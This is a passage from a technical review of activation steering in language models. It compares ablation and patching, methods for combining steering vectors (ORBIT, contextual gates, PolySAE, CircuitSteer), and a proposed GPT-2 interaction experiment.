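| Mary and John | 1.000 | 0.678 | 24.5% |
| Alice and Bob | 0.963 | 0.489 | 22.4% |
| Sarah and Tom | 0.999 | 0.546 | 16.8% |
| Anna and Mike | 1.000 | 0.852 | 76.1% |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.673 | 0.224 | 39.6% |

The gap ranged from 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where a patching effect of 1 means full recovery. In the Anna and Mike circuit, patching the six components restored the answer completely, but zeroing them left about three quarters of the difference between the prompts in place.

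One reason for the gap is that patching measures the difference between a component's effects on two prompts, while zero ablation measures its whole effect on one. If a component adds 5 to the score on one prompt and 4 on the other, patching between them changes the score by 1, while zeroing the component changes it by 5 or 4. The two experiments also started from different prompts, so other components were in different states. The gap therefore shows that one kind of intervention can't substitute for the other, but it doesn't measure how badly an ablation map would predict steering.

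Khemais also looked for a rule that would predict the sign of an interaction from the separate effects, and found none. Three of the circuits contained both a head and an MLP layer. Khemais measured one head-MLP pair in each, and the interactions were 7%, 12% and 33% of the summed sizes of the separate effects. In the Sarah and Tom circuit, both separate effects were positive and the interaction was negative. Three pairs are very little evidence, but the formula gives a reason to expect no such rule, because the separate effects don't determine uᵀ H̄ v.

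### What happens when researchers combine vectors

Subbiah and colleagues tested pairs of style vectors in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared four ways of combining them:

- Orthogonalized: remove the part of the second vector that lies along the first, then add both.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own layer.
- Tuned mean: average the two vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength.
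- Unit norm: scale the vectors to equal length, average them and apply one shared strength.

An AI judge scored how strongly each style came through and how coherent the text was, both out of 100. The table gives the average drop in style score compared with using one vector at a time.

| Method | Style lost, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Style lost, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
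| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The paper describes the loss as at least 15%, but that figure is in points. As a share of the single-vector score, the smallest loss is about 22%. With four vectors on email and summary tasks, most of the methods produced text with little or no sign of the intended styles.

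Averaging two vectors halves each one, which may account for part of the loss. But vectors added at different layers kept their full strength and still lost 19 to 27 points, so halving can't explain their loss. This loss is the change in the first style when the second vector is added, f(h+u+v) − f(h+u), which isn't necessarily an interaction. To get S, a researcher would also have to subtract the second vector's effect on the first style when used alone, which the paper does not report.

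Steering vectors can conflict without interacting. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between vectors for conversational tones in Llama 3.2 3B. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If all the vectors have length 1, adding the first pair moves the activation only 0.55 along each vector, while adding the second pair moves it 1.46.

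Suppose the conciseness score is the activation's position along the "concise" vector. The "concise" vector alone raises it by 1, the "expert" vector alone lowers it by 0.45, and the two together raise it by 0.55. The "expert" vector partly cancels the effect of the "concise" vector, but S is zero because single-vector tests would have predicted the combined result exactly. Unequal lengths cause a similar problem. Ghasemi and colleagues found that, in a set of personality traits, one vector could be up to 2.8 times as long as another, so it would dominate a plain sum.

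Their method, ORBIT, tries to avoid both problems without training anything:

1. For each trait, find a plane containing the steering vector and the main direction in which the examples vary otherwise.
2. Merge the planes into one shared subspace.
3. At each token, check which traits the activation points away from, and form a target direction that gives those traits the most weight.
4. Rotate the part of the activation inside the subspace to the target direction. Its length stays the same, and everything outside the subspace is unchanged.
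5. Optionally, add a small extra push towards the traits that need it.

Ghasemi and colleagues steered three models toward one, two or three attributes at a time, using a set of tones and a set of traits. ORBIT had a higher average score than both plain addition and K-Steering, which follows the gradients of a trained classifier, in 16 of the 18 settings. Plain addition scored slightly higher than ORBIT in the other two, which combined three tones in the two larger models. For pairs of traits in Llama 3.2 3B, the average score out of 10 was 1.76 without steering, 2.50 with addition, 1.87 with K-Steering and 4.03 with ORBIT. ORBIT was also the only method with a positive score in every setting on a measure that rewards improving all the attributes together.

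The advantage did not appear in a broader test. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, combined nine languages with 14 behaviours in nine models. ORBIT averaged 48.2 out of 100, about the same as plain addition at 49.6. Correcting the geometry of the vectors may help with only some sets of attributes.

### Why a small cosine does not prove independence

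Orthogonal vectors can still interact, because later layers can combine them even though adding one doesn't change the activation's position along the other. For example, if the score is xy, a unit vector along x and a unit vector along y have a cosine of 0. Starting from x = y = 0, adding either one alone leaves the score at 0 and adding both raises it to 1, so S is 1. Two identical vectors have no interaction if the score is linear. The cosine depends only on the directions of u and v, whereas the interaction also depends on the curvature of the later computation.

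Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* that orthogonality may nevertheless be a prerequisite for combining vectors. They steered four models to answer briefly in another language, adding each vector at the layer where it worked best. The language and conciseness vectors were close to orthogonal at most depths. Combining them worked well for some languages, but on average it generally did worse than asking for a short answer in the target language. Another pair of vectors, with cosines closer to zero, combined more reliably.

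Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to a slight overlap between the language and conciseness vectors in late layers. This explanation is weak, because they added the vectors much earlier, at layers 6 and 14 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The layers in between can also transform the effect of the first vector before the second is added. They measured brevity in tokens, relative to the model's unsteered answer. Some languages need more tokens to say the same thing, so changing the language can by itself lower the brevity score.

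Gurgurov and colleagues provide stronger evidence against relying on cosines. Their vectors also had low cosine similarity, and they kept the directions fixed while changing only how the strengths were set. In place of a constant, they trained a small gate for each vector that calculates its strength from the current activation. The scores combine success on each attribute with whether the text still answers the question:

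| Method | Average score for pairs |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed and active | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |

If the vectors were functionally independent, gates trained separately should have worked nearly as well as gates trained together. In Llama 3.1 8B, joint training also made the two gates more active at the same time and more likely to push with opposite signs, so the best strength for one vector depends on the other. Some of the gain may simply come from training the joint gates on examples of both attributes together, which the separate gates never saw.

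The same study gives a rough measure of combined side effects. Across four knowledge benchmarks and two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant-strength vector and 41.6% with two. One vector lowered accuracy by 8.4 points and two lowered it by 29.1, well above the 16.8 expected if the effects of two average vectors were additive. This suggests that a pair of vectors can damage general knowledge more than tests of each one would predict, but it isn't a clean measurement of S because the averages may not weight languages and behaviours in the same way.

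### Methods that use relations among features

Several recent methods choose steering directions using relations among sparse-autoencoder features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation by adding up one direction for each active feature. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add terms for pairs and triples:

reconstruction = constant + sum of zᵢdᵢ + sum of zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + triple terms

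Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and bᵢⱼ is an extra direction that appears only when features i and j are both active. In one example, features for "star" and "coffee" combine to represent Starbucks. The learned pair strengths had almost no correlation with how often the features occurred together (0.06), so the terms don't just reflect common combinations.

Koromilas and colleagues took 27 concepts made of two features and wrote 12 prompts for each. They steered GPT-2 small and checked how highly it ranked a target word. Steering with PolySAE directions raised the word's rank in 230 of 324 cases and lowered it in only three. For 21 of the 27 concepts, the word ranked higher on average with PolySAE directions than with directions from a standard autoencoder. With the features for "Canada" and "oil", for example, the model named the Keystone XL pipeline when steered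 with PolySAE directions and the Trans Mountain pipeline when steered with the standard ones.

However, the steering vector was dᵢ + dⱼ, the sum of the two single-feature directions, without the pair direction bᵢⱼ. The result is evidence that training with pair terms produces better single-feature directions, but it does not show that the pair terms themselves can steer a model. Adding bᵢⱼ and comparing the results would test that. The pair terms also describe how to reconstruct activations at one layer, not an interaction in the model's output.

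*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) draws an edge between two features in different layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. It keeps the 30 edges most specific to the target behaviour, averages the directions of the connected features in each layer, and adds the resulting vectors at all of those layers.

They compared CircuitSteer with eight baselines, including prompting, ordinary steering vectors at one or several layers, and two single-layer autoencoder methods. A result counted only if the behaviour score fell by at least 0.02 and the text stayed within set limits for perplexity, a measure of how improbable it is. The table shows the reductions:

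| Model | Behaviour | CircuitSteer | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Toxic continuations | 0.113 | 0.119 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Toxic comments | 0.072 | 0.027 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Anger | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sycophancy | 0.057 | None qualified |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxic continuations | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxic comments | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Anger | 0.091 | 0.147 |
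| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 0.156 | 0.356 |

CircuitSteer was best in three of the eight cases and was the only method that qualified in all eight. Its side effects were fairly small. On harmless prompts, median perplexity rose from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with 41.8 and 46.0 for two single-layer vectors.

Saadatinia and colleagues' tests give mixed support to their conclusion that aligning directions and using several layers are both necessary. On sycophancy in Gemma, only the full method qualified. But on sycophancy in Llama, a single-layer version achieved a larger reduction (0.193 against 0.128) with less disruption to the text, and dropping the alignment rule slightly improved the result for toxic continuations in Gemma. The edges are based on co-activation and cosine similarity, so they are guesses about which features influence each other.

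*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to map-guided steering, which directly measures how features influence each other. The paper aims to make models rely on a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers picked features that correlate with this behaviour, then strengthened each one on its own and recorded which others became more active. The main candidates for steering were features activated by many others.

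This worked better than steering all the correlated features at once. Average accuracy over three models and two datasets was 66.8%, compared with 56.7% for the best such baseline. More than half of the gain came from one of the six model-dataset combinations, Gemma 2 9B on Macnoise, where accuracy rose from 43.0% to 75.8%. On questions that the models already answered correctly from the document, steering the smaller set of features usually did less harm. For Gemma 2 9B on the other dataset, accuracy on these questions was 99.2% with the selected features and 76.8% with the full set.

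Zhang and colleagues measured how one feature changes another, not how two edits combine to affect the output. Two strongly linked features can still have additive effects, and a large interaction can occur without any link. They acknowledge that their graph doesn't rule out backup circuits. They also note that activating several circuits with the same function may bring no benefit, which is how a subadditive pair would behave under steering.

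### Testing a map by using it

A map that fits past measurements well may still be a poor guide to steering. Erramilli tested this in a small model that tracks the hidden states of two simple random processes. One procedure chose each edit from an estimate of the model's internal state, and another carried it out. Erramilli varied only the estimate, trying ten versions. Versions with larger errors led to worse control, with a rank correlation of 0.95. In another test, moving the target state closer to its goal could coincide with more movement in a state that was supposed to stay fixed, so success on the target is not evidence that an edit is selective.

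A map of pairwise interactions sometimes doesn't help with steering. In Erramilli's test on Qwen2.5-7B, described in the previous section, an additive model reached an R² of 0.983, and adding pair terms gave no detectable improvement. Someone steering with those directions at those strengths could ignore interactions.

Stronger edits might behave differently. If the curvature is constant, doubling the strength of both vectors quadruples S, while the linear part of each separate effect only doubles. Erramilli therefore recommends testing at the strength the researcher intends to use. Extrapolating from very small edits is unreliable because scaling up their effects also scales up the measurement error.

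### An experiment that has not been done

None of the steering methods above starts from joint ablations. Using an ablation-derived interaction map to plan steering remains a proposal. GPT-2 small would be a good place to test it, because so many of its interactions are already known:

1. Zero-ablate the heads of the indirect-object circuit singly and in pairs, using half of the sentence templates. Measure the effects on the logit difference and on the model's loss on ordinary text.
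2. Choose pairs with large positive, large negative and near-zero interactions, matched as closely as possible for their separate effects.
3. On the remaining templates, scale each pair's outputs to 0.5, 1.5 and 2 times their normal size, and calculate S from four runs. Repeat this with ordinary steering vectors.
4. Check how well the ablation map predicts the sign and size of S at each strength.
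5. Use the map to choose edits for a stated goal, such as raising the logit difference by 1 with the least damage to ordinary text. Compare them with edits chosen from separate effects, from cosines and from a copy of the map with its entries shuffled. Allow each method the same number of runs.

The existing data already give one prediction to test. Under zero ablation, the interaction between the name movers and their backups is 1.27 logits. If the curvature were constant, doubling the outputs of both groups would raise the logit difference by 1.27 less than the sum of the gains from doubling each group alone. The real shortfall is probably much smaller, because the backups contribute little while the name movers are working. If the shortfall were far from 1.27, that would mean the map describes the effects of removing heads but is little help in predicting the effects of strengthening them.

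Researchers could also measure the steering interactions directly instead of using an ablation map. For eight vectors at one strength, testing every vector and every pair takes 37 runs per prompt, while mapping every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,441. The ablation map would be worth the extra runs mainly if it could narrow down a large set of possible edits, or if researchers could reuse it for many different goals.
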